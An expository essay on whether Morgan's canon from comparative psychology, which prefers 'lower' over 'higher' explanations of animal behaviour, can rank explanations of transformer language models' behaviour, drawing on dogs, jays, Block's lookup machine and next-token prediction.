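# What counts as a "lower" psychological explanation for an artificial system

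## What is Morgan's canon, and why does an AI system have no place on its scale?

Morgan's canon is the rule that psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one is enough. A faculty here is a mental capacity, such as association, memory or reasoning, that someone posits to explain behaviour. The rule comes from comparative psychology, the study of how the minds of different species compare, and is named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a professor of geology and zoology at Bristol whose main interest was animal minds. Psychologists have used it for more than a century out of concern that observers read too much into clever behaviour, and the same concern now applies to AI systems. But Morgan based his ranking of faculties on evolution, and AI systems did not evolve, so applying the rule to them requires another way to decide what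 counts as lower.

*Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason* (Radick, 2000) dates the first statement of the rule to August 1892. Later writers quote the 1894 wording from *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, in which Morgan ruled out treating any action "as the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if one could attribute it to a faculty "which stands lower in the psychological scale". He later had doubts about the word "faculty" because it suggested a mind made up of separate departments. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) notes that in later editions Morgan allowed readers to substitute "psychological processes". In the revised rule, he gave preference to "processes which stand lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development", which made the scale explicitly evolutionary. Morgan also limited the rule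 by allowing a psychologist to explain a particular act by a higher process when independent evidence already shows that the animal has that process.

### The dog and the latch

Morgan's best-known example is his fox terrier, Tony, who could let himself out into the road by putting his head under the gate's latch, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to swing open. A visitor who saw only this would probably conclude that Tony knew what the latch was for.

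Morgan had watched the habit from its beginning. The gate had upright iron bars, as did the low walls beside it. When Morgan first let Tony out at the front door, the dog ran along the wall for three or four minutes, pushing his head through one gap after another to look at the road. He had often gone out by the gate and could have watched Morgan work the latch, but he paid the gate no special attention. Then he happened to lift the latch with his head. He had already pulled back and begun looking out elsewhere when he noticed the gate moving and ran out. From that day Morgan left Tony to open the gate himself. Tony gradually stopped trying the wrong gaps, but it took him nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to go straight to the right one.

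Two explanations fit the finished trick. Tony may have learned by trial and error to connect that spot with getting out, or he may have formed a general idea of a means that suited his end. Morgan called the first "intelligence" and the second "reason", and conceded that nobody could look into the dog's mind to decide. Since trial and error was enough to explain the trick, the canon favoured intelligence. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, stress how much Morgan relied here on knowing the whole history of the trick. Someone who sees only the skilled performance can easily mistake the result of many trials for the result of reasoning. Morgan used his ranking to decide which explanation to prefer, and used the three weeks of fumbling to check that this explanation was adequate.

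### The ladder behind the rule

Thomas lists Morgan's chapters in order, and the order reflects the ranking. The laws of association come first, followed by memory, the senses and movement. The perception of relations comes much later, followed by conceptual thought and then reason.

That order rested on a picture of evolution. In Morgan's account, animals form diverging lines of increasing bodily complexity, mental complexity increases with it, and humans have so far gone furthest in both. Higher faculties develop out of "lower precursors". An animal may therefore have the precursor without the higher faculty, so nobody should assume the higher one without good reason. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) identify two premises in this reasoning: that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only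 if it brings a new advantage.

"Ladder" is a slightly loose word for this, because Morgan thought it more likely that each faculty varies separately between species. A dog might surpass a human being in the lowest faculty, fall short in the next and lack the highest altogether. He thought this more likely than a dog matching a person in the lower faculties and lacking only the higher ones, or having every human faculty in evenly reduced form. The order of the faculties stays the same despite this variation, because it is an order of evolutionary descent.

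Morgan's scale does not rank explanations by simplicity. He foresaw the objection that crediting an animal with reason is often simpler than reconstructing a long chain of associations. He agreed that it often seems so, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He pointed out that creation by decree is a simpler story than evolution, and that a sudden rift in the earth is a simpler origin for the Colorado canyon than ages of wear by a stream, yet science accepts neither. The same is true of Tony, since "he understood the latch" is four words long and the better explanation takes a page.

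Radick argues that in 1892 Morgan based his doubts about animal reason on the philologist Friedrich Max Müller's doctrine that there is no reason without language, and that he had moved to the evolutionary defence by 1894. The earlier argument would be of little use with a chatbot, which produces fluent language whatever goes on inside it.

### What a transformer is

The AI systems discussed here are mainly language models, the programs behind chatbots, which usually use a design called the transformer. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that a common number such as 100 may be a single token. In that case, the network does not receive the digits one by one.

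The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a second step reworks the list at each position separately. Each step adds its results to the existing lists. After the last block, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

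The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what the blocks do to the lists. A large model has many billions of parameters, which start out more or less random. In training, the network predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. After this has been repeated over trillions of tokens, the network can translate, summarise and answer questions, although nobody wrote rules for any of those tasks. Developers then usually train it further to behave as an assistant.

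A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. This is a demanding definition because plenty of states carry information that the network never uses. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". In one of their methods, they found the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) with the strongest causal effect on success at a task, then averaged the outputs of those heads into one list of numbers that represents the task. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as a few heads that together find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy whatever followed it.

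Researchers can read every parameter of a transformer and change any of them, so they can inspect it far more closely than Morgan could inspect his dog Tony. But this access doesn't show them whether one circuit is higher or lower than another.

### What goes missing

The controls used in animal psychology carry over well enough to AI systems, but the canon's ranking of faculties does not. Still, it is easy to understand why people want to apply the canon to these systems. Voudouris and colleagues compare Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner, with image classifiers that rival people at naming objects but fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. They also warn against underestimating abilities. Early studies denied that dogs can keep track of hidden objects, when the test itself had distracted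 the dogs. To avoid both mistakes, they recommend borrowing the methods of animal psychology, especially controls for rival explanations.

Morgan could argue that association came before reason somewhere in a dog's ancestry, because dogs descend from animals with simpler minds. A transformer has no such ancestry, since engineers chose its architecture and an algorithm set its parameters. Morgan also inferred that dogs' minds resemble human minds from the similarity of their brains, especially the cerebral hemispheres, and a transformer has no brain to compare. It is doubtful that a transformer even has faculties to rank. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), language models presumably lack psychological faculties in the human sense, meaning partly separate capacities, one of which can hold back another. And in a network that acquired everything through one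 training process, whatever performs a higher function need not depend on something that performs a lower one.

Morgan saw that the scale has limits. He imagined a chronometer that must interpret other timepieces by what it knows of its own works. It can interpret other chronometers and less finished pieces built on the same principles, but it does better to give no opinion on a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum. Morgan treated insects like the kitchen clock. He was sure that ants and bees profit from experience, but he confined the book to the higher vertebrates because insects' nervous systems differ so much from ours. A transformer lacks even the remote ancestry that insects share with us.

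### Stand-ins for ancestry

One might object that language models do have ancestors, since developers make new models from earlier ones by fine-tuning (further training on new data) or by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Researchers have also built family trees of these models. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapted a method from population genetics, treating the tokens a model generates as gene variants. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 305 models. They drew 100 prompts from each of six standard question sets, converted every model's answers into numbers that reflect their meaning, compressed these into a short vector for each model and built a tree from the distances between the vectors. The tree fits the known history reasonably well, including a general change of architecture, and shows some relationships that nobody had documented.

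The tree is useful as a record of kinship but a poor substitute for Morgan's ladder, mainly because Wu and colleagues measure likeness in what models output. Two models that give the same answers by different internal means would be placed together on the tree, whereas the canon is meant to choose between different explanations of the same behaviour. Descent between models also has no upward direction, since neither fine-tuning nor distillation resembles a higher faculty growing out of its precursor. A fine-tuned model starts with a complete copy of its parent's parameters, and a distilled model is often smaller and weaker than the one it learned from.

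The order in which abilities appear during training looks more promising, since it resembles the development that Morgan watched in Tony. Liu and colleagues took models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, and tested them on 91 small tasks at intervals during training. They counted a task as acquired once accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The order was very similar across models, with a mean rank correlation of .81 over 45 pairs of models. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on strings of letters, extracting facts from a passage, elementary logic, simple world knowledge, and multi-step arithmetic.

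There are several reasons to hesitate before calling this order a ladder. The agreement drops substantially if a task counts as acquired when a model reaches some fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues also built some tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as forming "running" and then putting it in capitals. Of 76 comparisons, 54 went as expected, but in 22 the compound task appeared before one or both of its components. Finally, the models were fairly small and were followed over at most their first trillion tokens of training, so the order may not hold for much larger ones.

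Even a perfectly regular training order would be an order of tasks, and the canon ranks the processes by which a system performs them. These models succeeded at elementary logic before simple world knowledge, whereas Morgan placed memory well below reason. In the logic tasks, a model is told, for example, that rain wets the ground and that it is raining, and has to answer that the ground is wet. The processes may be ranked differently in machines than in animals, or the models may have answered by following a familiar pattern of words, without reasoning. Choosing between these readings requires already knowing which explanation is lower, so the training order cannot supply the ranking by itself.

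### One answer, several explanations

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and that Ben moves them to a coat pocket while she is away. The user asks where Anna will look first when she comes back. The chatbot correctly answers "in the drawer", although the keys are no longer there.

The training text may have contained so many stories of this kind that the network completes a familiar pattern. It may follow a rough rule, such as naming the place that the absent person touched last. It may keep a record of what each character has witnessed, without having anything that deserves to be called a concept of belief. Or it may attribute a false belief to Anna and use it to predict what she will do. Its behaviour is consistent with all four explanations. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*,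 report that language models often match or beat people on such stories but fail after simple modifications, which leaves it open whether they infer mental states or use shallow heuristics.

Sohail and colleagues had models and people play repeated games against a computer opponent, then tested which of several strategies best fitted the choices. The simplest strategy learns from payoffs alone, another tracks what the opponent has done, and the most elaborate also allows for the opponent's reaction to the player. This loosely ranks the strategies by depth of belief about the other player. Sohail and colleagues found signs of such beliefs in the models' play, to a degree that varied with the developer and the size of the model. But the ranking covers only strategies within a game and is based only on choices, so it does not show what computation in the network produced those choices.

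Predicting the next token is the chatbot's task, and the four explanations of the answer about Anna differ over how the network performs it. A sceptic may say that the chatbot is only predicting the next token and that this is the lowest explanation available, but the description is true under all four. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that such claims need further justification. Which of the four is lowest depends on the measure. Many people would choose the familiar pattern because it is the least like human thought. But a network that answers from thousands of remembered stories may need more parameters than one with a small circuit that tracks who saw what, and by that measure the pattern would be the higher explanation.

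## What have "higher" and "lower" been taken to mean?

Psychologists who study animals have never agreed on what makes one explanation lower than another. Most now read Morgan's canon as a rule of parsimony, a preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well, although Morgan denied that simplicity was a reliable sign of truth. This reading doesn't settle the question, because the literature contains at least nine definitions of "simpler", and applying them to the same animals gives different results. Most of the nine have some counterpart in a transformer, so the same disagreement arises there.

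### What psychologists understand by the canon

Philosophers have often criticised Morgan's canon based on what they assume psychologists believe about it. Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues (2025), in *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, surveyed about 220 comparative psychologists on the canon, parsimony and the distinction between associative and cognitive explanations. An associative explanation appeals to learned links between stimuli, actions and rewards, while a cognitive one appeals to something more, such as planning or memory of particular events.

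Halina (2026), one of the researchers who ran the survey, writes in the encyclopedia entry *Morgan's Canon* that parsimony was the dominant reading of the canon. Halina adds that the scientists did not seem to regard the canon as a distinction between associative and cognitive explanations, although much published work by philosophers and psychologists does. About half thought that the canon, the distinction or both helped them design control experiments. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it less dogmatically than before.

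*The hidden side of animal cognition research*, an earlier survey published in 2021, found that 38.6 per cent of 210 researchers agreed somewhat that the canon is important when interpreting results, and 31.9 per cent agreed strongly. Sixteen respondents qualified or criticised the canon in the comment box. One wrote that it "often leads to more bias rather than less".

People can endorse the canon in a questionnaire and still disagree about what it requires. Two researchers who both prefer the simpler explanation will choose differently if one counts mental processes and the other counts evolutionary changes. In Halina's example, chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, so the hypothesis that they share the human ability to learn about causes may require fewer evolutionary changes. But it requires more mental processes, because it credits chimpanzees with causal learning as well as association,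 rather than association alone.

### Nine definitions of simplicity

*Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (Voudouris, 2026) collects nine definitions from the literature on animal minds. Most of them tie simplicity to a feature of a process that scientists could measure, at least in principle. The last column of the table extends the list to transformers, which Voudouris did not discuss.

| Definition | In animals, the simpler process is the one that... | What it could measure in a transformer |
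|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | is more like the processes behind human behaviour | Likeness to human thought, judged from errors or from internal workings |
| Ubiquity | occurs in more species | The share of models, from different developers, that have the process |
| Recency | evolved longer ago | How early in training the process appears |
| Biological process | uses less energy | Compute, the amount of arithmetic the process takes |
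| Computational | computes more efficiently | The number of steps, or how fast that number grows with the length of the input |
| Cladistic | was present in an ancestral species | No clear value; at most, presence in the model from which developers fine-tuned this one |
| Ontological | has fewer distinct sub-processes | The number of circuits, once someone has decided where one ends and the next begins |
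| Representational | uses simpler representations | Whether the network represents only where the keys are, or also where someone thinks they are |
| Minimal experience | needs less learning | The amount of training text the process needs before it works |

Energy use can easily be translated into compute, but total compute cannot distinguish between two explanations of the same answer unless one of them involves a long chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. This is because an ordinary transformer does about the same arithmetic for each token whichever of its circuits matter to the answer. Training data has a similar problem, since a given network was trained on one fixed body of text. The comparison has to be between how much of that text each proposed process would have needed, and finding out may require training more networks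 on less text.

Some of the definitions contradict each other. Under anthropomorphic simplicity, which Voudouris associates with Morgan's contemporary George Romanes, the human-like process is the simpler one. This conflicts with ubiquity, because the processes behind human language and reasoning are rare among animals. Morgan proposed the canon partly to get rid of anthropomorphic simplicity.

Ranking explanations by how little experience they require also upsets the usual order. Associative learning is common but needs a lot of practice. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, is much rarer, but an animal that had it could reach the same behaviour with far less learning, so some researchers have called it the simpler explanation. Similarly, if a network needs less training text to learn to track beliefs than to learn the familiar pattern, then a grasp of belief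 is the lower explanation, by this measure, for the chatbot's answer about Anna's keys.

A single definition can support both sides of a dispute. In 2020 the biologists Fayet, Hansen and Biro described two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks, and interpreted this as tool use. Farrar replied that the birds could have been playing with the sticks and scratched themselves by accident. Ubiquity favours Farrar's explanation, since birds often scratch themselves and seldom use tools. Cladistic simplicity also favours it if one looks at other water birds, such as herons and cormorants, which play with objects. But puffins build nests, which already requires them to judge and handle materials, so cladistic simplicity favours tool use if one looks at the puffins' own known abilities, as Voudouris points out.

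### Two models of a jay

The puffin dispute rests on two sightings. Corvids, the crow family, are a better test of the definitions because there are many experiments on them and two explanations precise enough to run on a computer. Jays hide food and return for it hours, days or months later. They search less for food that will have rotted by then, and they stop hiding food in places where it has gone missing. Some researchers see this as mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones, and others think associative learning is enough to explain it.

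Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built a model of each view. They simulated 28 published experiments and compared the results with 1,568 measurements from real birds. Both models contain a module for hunger and one for storing which food is where and how long it has been there. The models differ in how a bird decides where to hide food.

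In the Plastic Caching Model, the bird has a numerical preference for hiding each kind of food in each tray. Finding fresh food in a tray raises the preference, and finding rotten food or nothing lowers it. This module keeps no record of the visit. In the Planning-By-Replay Model, the bird keeps a dated list of the trays it saw, how hungry it was and what it found. Before hiding anything, it searches the list for moments that resemble the present one, runs through the next few entries, and favours the tray if the visits recorded in those entries ended well.

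In one experiment, jays could hide worms in tray A but not in tray B, which had a Perspex cover. For half of the birds, the experimenter secretly moved the worms from A to B before the birds came back. After two rounds of this, all the birds could choose either tray. Those whose worms had been moved mostly chose B, and the others mostly chose A. The Plastic Caching Model reproduces this because finding tray A empty lowers the bird's preference for it. In the replay model, the bird replays its failed visits to A while deciding.

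Replay fitted the experiments no better than plastic caching, and Brea and colleagues concluded that mental time travel is not necessary to explain them. However, with as many simulated birds as real ones (4 to 24), only about half of the simulated experiments matched the original on its main statistical tests. With ten times as many birds, the Plastic Caching Model reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of the most significant tests. Brea and colleagues also had to tune each model separately for each experiment, because no single setting captured the differences between experiments.

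Plastic caching is the simpler explanation under most of the nine definitions. Voudouris notes that associative learning is more widespread than mental time travel and possibly older, and that storing a preference takes less energy and computation than replaying the past. Mental time travel is simpler under anthropomorphic simplicity, because people relive events. Ubiquity and anthropomorphic simplicity therefore lead to opposite rankings of two explanations that fit the same data about equally well.

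Minimal experience might also favour replay. In the Plastic Caching Model, a failed search reduces the stored preference by at most a fifth, while in the replay model a single remembered failure can influence the next decision. Ontological simplicity is hard to apply. Voudouris treats replay as an extra process added to association, but each model has three modules, and whether replay involves more processes depends on how finely one divides the third.

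Another reason Brea and colleagues give for regarding replay as the more demanding process is that they could not find a simple way to build it out of neurons and known rules for how connections between neurons change. For a transformer, replay is the easier of the two, because the text so far is already an ordered list of past events, and attention can search it for passages like the current one. The copying circuit described earlier is a crude form of replay. A transformer cannot easily learn as the plastic jay does, by adjusting a stored connection after each disappointment, because its parameters normally stay fixed after training. If "lower" means easier to build from the available parts, the two processes can rank in opposite orders for a jay and a transformer.

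### An order and a reason to prefer one end of it

The philosopher Tobias Starzak argues that none of these conflicting definitions can be clearly the right one. The canon needs both an order of psychological processes and a reason to prefer explanations from the lower end. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, restates the argument with an analogy. Rankings of human beauty differ between cultures and generations, but no ranking gives grounds for thinking that the people at the bottom are better than those at the top. Similarly, ranking processes by age, energy use or number of parts gives no reason to believe the lower explanation. Starzak also denies that the lower hypothesis is automatically more probable.

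Irina Meketa, as summarised by Voudouris, objects to particular definitions. She argues that measuring ubiquity by counting species is circular. Psychologists believe associative learning is everywhere partly because they have accepted associative explanations by default wherever these were available. Even textbook cases of conditioning have at least one rival explanation, based on the information a signal carries. A survey of language models could go wrong in the same way. If researchers look for copying circuits first and stop when they find one, copying will seem to be the most widespread process whatever else the models contain.

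Meketa argues against using "higher" to mean "more recently evolved", because evolution does not steadily add more advanced systems to simpler ones. Similar systems evolve separately in different lineages, and lineages lose systems they once had. The flightless cormorant, for example, descends from a bird that could fly. An ability that evolved late may therefore be less elaborate than the one it replaced.

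Starzak would drop the canon and prefer the explanation with more evidence. Mercado replies that evidence about animal minds seldom decides between explanations, because most experiments are compatible with several accounts of what the animal remembers or understands. Research on jays partly supports Mercado, since two quite different models fit 28 experiments. But Brea and colleagues also used their models to design a new experiment, which they expect to distinguish the two with a moderate number of birds. Finding where the predictions differ required stating both explanations exactly, and ranking them did not help. Voudouris accepts the case against using simplicity to choose between hypotheses and keeps simplicity only as an aid to thinking of new ones.

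Using an unjustified ranking also leads to errors, because defaulting to the lower explanation gives the wrong answer when the animal has the higher process. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, argues that psychologists have extended the canon to contexts for which Morgan never intended it, and that it has led them to interpret animal behaviour too mechanistically.

### Levels that depend on each other

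The order may be one of dependence rather than simplicity. Allen-Hermanson (2005), in *Morgan's Canon Revisited*, suggests that Morgan's distinction between higher and lower faculties was an early form of the idea of supervenience, in which facts at one level determine the facts at another. The temperature of a gas supervenes on the motion of its molecules, so two gases whose molecules moved in exactly the same way could not differ in temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* describes this as a one-way dependence of the higher level on the lower, and notes that very different physical arrangements can give rise to the same higher-level property.

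Applied to a transformer, this gives "lower" a definite meaning. The parameters and the input fix all the activity inside the network, so the arithmetic is the lowest level, and circuits, representations and any beliefs the network might have are higher. But explanations at different levels are compatible. A gas can be hot and consist of fast molecules, and a network can keep track of what Anna saw by multiplying numbers. The canon is supposed to help us choose between rival explanations, such as whether the network completes a familiar pattern or attributes a false belief to Anna. Those two explanations differ over what the arithmetic amounts to, and supervenience does not put either below the other. Allen-Hermanson does not claim that this reading saves the canon, and concludes that neither the original nor any of the recent reinterpretations offers anything useful to cognitive ethology,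 the study of animal minds through natural behaviour.

### Morgan's own argument

Dependence becomes more useful when combined with a claim about how faculties arise. Philosophers have generally thought Morgan's argument for the canon was fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober disagree, although they mainly want to show where the argument fits in Morgan's wider framework, not to defend the canon. They trace the argument to the two premises mentioned earlier: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both are true, they meet Starzak's challenge, because the first puts the faculties in order and the second gives a reason to start from the lower end.

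Morgan's dog Tony shows how the premises can work together. Suppose trial and error is enough to explain how he opens the gate. If Tony could also reason, he would still be capable of trial and error, which would already get him through the gate. Reason would give dogs no new advantage in tasks like this, so it would have evolved only if it helped them with something else. The opened gate is therefore no evidence of reason, and anyone who suspects that dogs can reason should look for what else it would help them do.

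The argument needs both premises. If a dog could have reason without trial and error, reason might have evolved because it helped with tasks like opening gates, and either faculty could explain Tony's trick. If faculties could evolve without bringing any advantage, Tony might be able to reason but never do anything that trial and error could not, so failing to find further feats would be only weak evidence that he lacked reason. The argument also explains the exception that Morgan allowed, because independent evidence that an animal has the higher process is also evidence of the further advantage that the argument requires.

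Both premises can be doubted even for animals. Lineages can lose flight, so they might also lose a lower faculty after a higher one has taken over its function, and traits can spread by chance or as side effects of other traits. But both premises are claims about how minds came to be, so evidence can support or undermine them, and we can ask whether they hold for a system with a different history.

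### Gradient descent in the place of selection

Gradient descent is the nearest thing to natural selection in a transformer's history. This algorithm adjusts the network's parameters during training to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted the training text. It strengthens a process inside the network if doing so lowers the loss, much as natural selection spreads a trait that helps animals reproduce.

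The premise that a higher process always comes with a lower one has little support for artificial systems. Evolution works on animals that already survive, so it has to build on whatever they have. Gradient descent starts from roughly random numbers and can adjust all of them at every step, and the network doesn't have to pass through an associative stage before it does anything else. The small models that Liu and colleagues followed sometimes mastered a compound task before its parts. Training that adds a new ability can also erase an earlier one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

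Some circuits depend on others. In a common form of the copying circuit, one attention head marks each token with the token that came before it, and a later head uses those marks to find the right place to copy from. Disabling the first head stops the second from working properly, but the first does not need the second. This is a real order of lower and higher that researchers can establish by experiment, but it applies only when one part uses another. It would put pattern completion below belief tracking only if the network tracked beliefs by completing patterns.

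The premise about new advantages holds up better, with a reduction in loss replacing an advantage in reproduction. Gradient descent does not directly favour a process that leaves the loss unchanged. However, Morgan's argument assumes that the lower faculty is already in place when the higher one begins to evolve, so the higher one must add something. In a network, two processes can start from nothing at the same time, and the same training examples can strengthen both as long as some error remains. The network may end up with two ways of producing one behaviour, and the higher process would then have developed because it helped produce a behaviour that the lower one is enough to explain.

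Brain tissue also uses energy whether or not it does anything useful, so selection tends to remove tissue that brings no benefit. An idle circuit in an ordinary transformer adds no computation, because the program performs the same multiplications anyway. The closest equivalent to this selection pressure is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step unless fitting the data increases it again.

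Even if every process has to lower the loss, this may not help a sceptic much. Morgan could plausibly say that a fox terrier would gain very little from reason. But much of a language model's training text is about what people believe, want and hide, so a process that tracks beliefs could improve predictions across novels, court reports and online arguments, whether or not the question about Anna's keys requires it. The premise is still a reason to look for cases where belief tracking would succeed and pattern completion would fail, but it is not a reason to expect to find none.

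Fine-tuning comes closest to the conditions Morgan had in mind. A fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent model could do, so the new training mainly strengthens processes that correct errors the inherited processes still make. If the parent already handled a task well, the fine-tuned model's success at that task is poor evidence that it has acquired a higher process. Developers who have kept the parent can test it on the same task.

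## Is it the theory or the mechanism that should be simple?

When people call one explanation simpler than another, they may mean that the theory takes fewer words to state, or that the mechanism it describes inside the system has fewer parts. Voudouris's nine definitions all concern mechanisms, since they rank processes in the animal. In arguments about AI, however, people often offer a short description of a system as evidence that nothing elaborate happens inside it.

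That inference fails because the two kinds of simplicity vary independently. The shorter account of Tony and the latch, for example, credited him with reason. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), mention two-neuron networks with such varied behavior that researchers have studied them intensively to work out the range. A mechanism with almost no parts can therefore need a long theory. The best-known example of the reverse, a huge mechanism with a very short theory, is imaginary.

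### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers first list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each, and then keep only those in which the second party always replies sensibly. The programmers might give the replies a consistent character by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

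A judge then types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence from it. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it types. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

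Block also estimates the size of the list. The psychologist George Miller put the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences at about 10³⁰, and Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, though he admits this figure is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

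A smaller version stores the conversations as a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each thing the judge might type, so the tree branches only on the judge's remarks. With 50 remarks from the judge, the tree still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Even if a single atom could hold a reply, the universe would have too few atoms for the judge's sixth remark, which needs 10⁹⁰ replies. If the judge could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, the tree would need about 10⁵⁰ replies, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

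The machine needs very few steps to find a reply, though. If the possible remarks at each point are in alphabetical order, it can find the right one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 50 comparisons for 10¹⁵ remarks, or about 2,500 for the whole hour. The tree machine is therefore far simpler than any chatbot if we count steps, even though it would have to store too many items to exist.

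Another of Block's imaginary machines imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It stores far less than the lookup machine, only the laws of motion and each particle's starting position, velocity and charge, but it does far more calculation for each reply. Block also doubts that this machine is intelligent. Its theory is about as short as the lookup machine's, although the internal workings of the two machines have almost nothing in common.

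Critics object that the lookup machine is physically impossible. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. Others would require an intelligent system to avoid this explosion in size, but Block points out that this concedes that internal processing matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

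Size does matter when explaining a real chatbot. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store 16 trillion bits, far too few for the 10⁷⁵ replies needed by the judge's fifth remark. Pure lookup therefore cannot explain how a chatbot converses freely for an hour, even though the theory is very short. A sceptic could instead propose a mixture, as Block does when he suggests a machine with relatively few trees plus a bag of tricks. The tricks would resemble those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code by reacting to key words such as "father". A mixture might well explain some of a chatbot's answers, but the theory would no longer be short, because the sceptic would have to specify which replies the network stores and which tricks it uses.

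### "It only predicts the next token"

This common description of language models is a short theory about a very large mechanism. The training goal it refers to really is short. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes it in one line, as a search for the parameters θ that minimise the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it, and the sum covers every token in the training text. A token that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

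*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls next-token prediction "astonishingly simple" as an idea, while noting that training has to optimise billions of parameters. In the training formula, the single letter θ stands for all of these learned parameters. Printing 70 billion of them, at five digits each and 3,000 digits to a page, would take about 117 million pages. Engineers used the formula to judge the parameters during training, but the values also depend on the architecture, the random starting values and trillions of tokens of text. The formula also doesn't specify what computation the trained parameters perform.

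Very different mechanisms can serve the same goal, such as predicting the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a program could store how often each token follows each other token and make predictions by looking up one row of the table. That table would have 2.5 billion entries, and one that took the last two tokens into account would have 125 trillion. A small transformer language model with 2.5 billion parameters can use thousands of earlier tokens, so it must be doing something other than looking up rows in such a table. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) suggests that a system using only the previous token might deserve the label "mere next token predictor", but would be bad at answering questions.

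The description also fits almost anything that produces text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that, by the chain rule of probability, next-token predictors can express any distribution over tokens. The chain rule states that the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. We can therefore describe even Block's lookup machine or a person dictating a letter as a next-token predictor.

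Training a network toward a goal also doesn't guarantee that it will achieve that goal. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* distinguishes generating text one token at a time from training on real text, where the network always sees the correct earlier tokens. It describes a straightforward task on which this kind of training fails to produce a good next-token predictor.

Supporters of the next-token description can reply that it is true. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does" and finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. The description is a reasonable account of the task, but it doesn't explain how a network solves the problems.

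The training goal can still help to explain behaviour. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains a model's weaknesses, and why some of its successes are surprising, by the problem the model must solve in training. One such success is with rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. But the paper defines that problem to include the distribution of training text and the architecture as well as the task, so the useful theory is longer than a one-line statement of the goal.

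Grzankowski and colleagues compare a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction alone cannot explain why the baseball system is bad at describing how to whisk an egg. They also argue that a product's function can change as people redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after its makers added colours and moulds. Similarly, developers train language models further to answer questions and give advice, so predicting tokens is no longer their only function. This is a good argument about what the systems are for, but it does not reveal the mechanism either, because a network could have the function of giving advice and do this by completing familiar patterns.

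Much of the disagreement comes from the word "only". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments meant to debunk the attribution of mental states to language models, and finds that they repeatedly beg the question against the alternatives. A clear case would be inferring from a network's training goal that it has no beliefs. The inference works only if a network cannot acquire beliefs while learning to predict well, which is the point in dispute.

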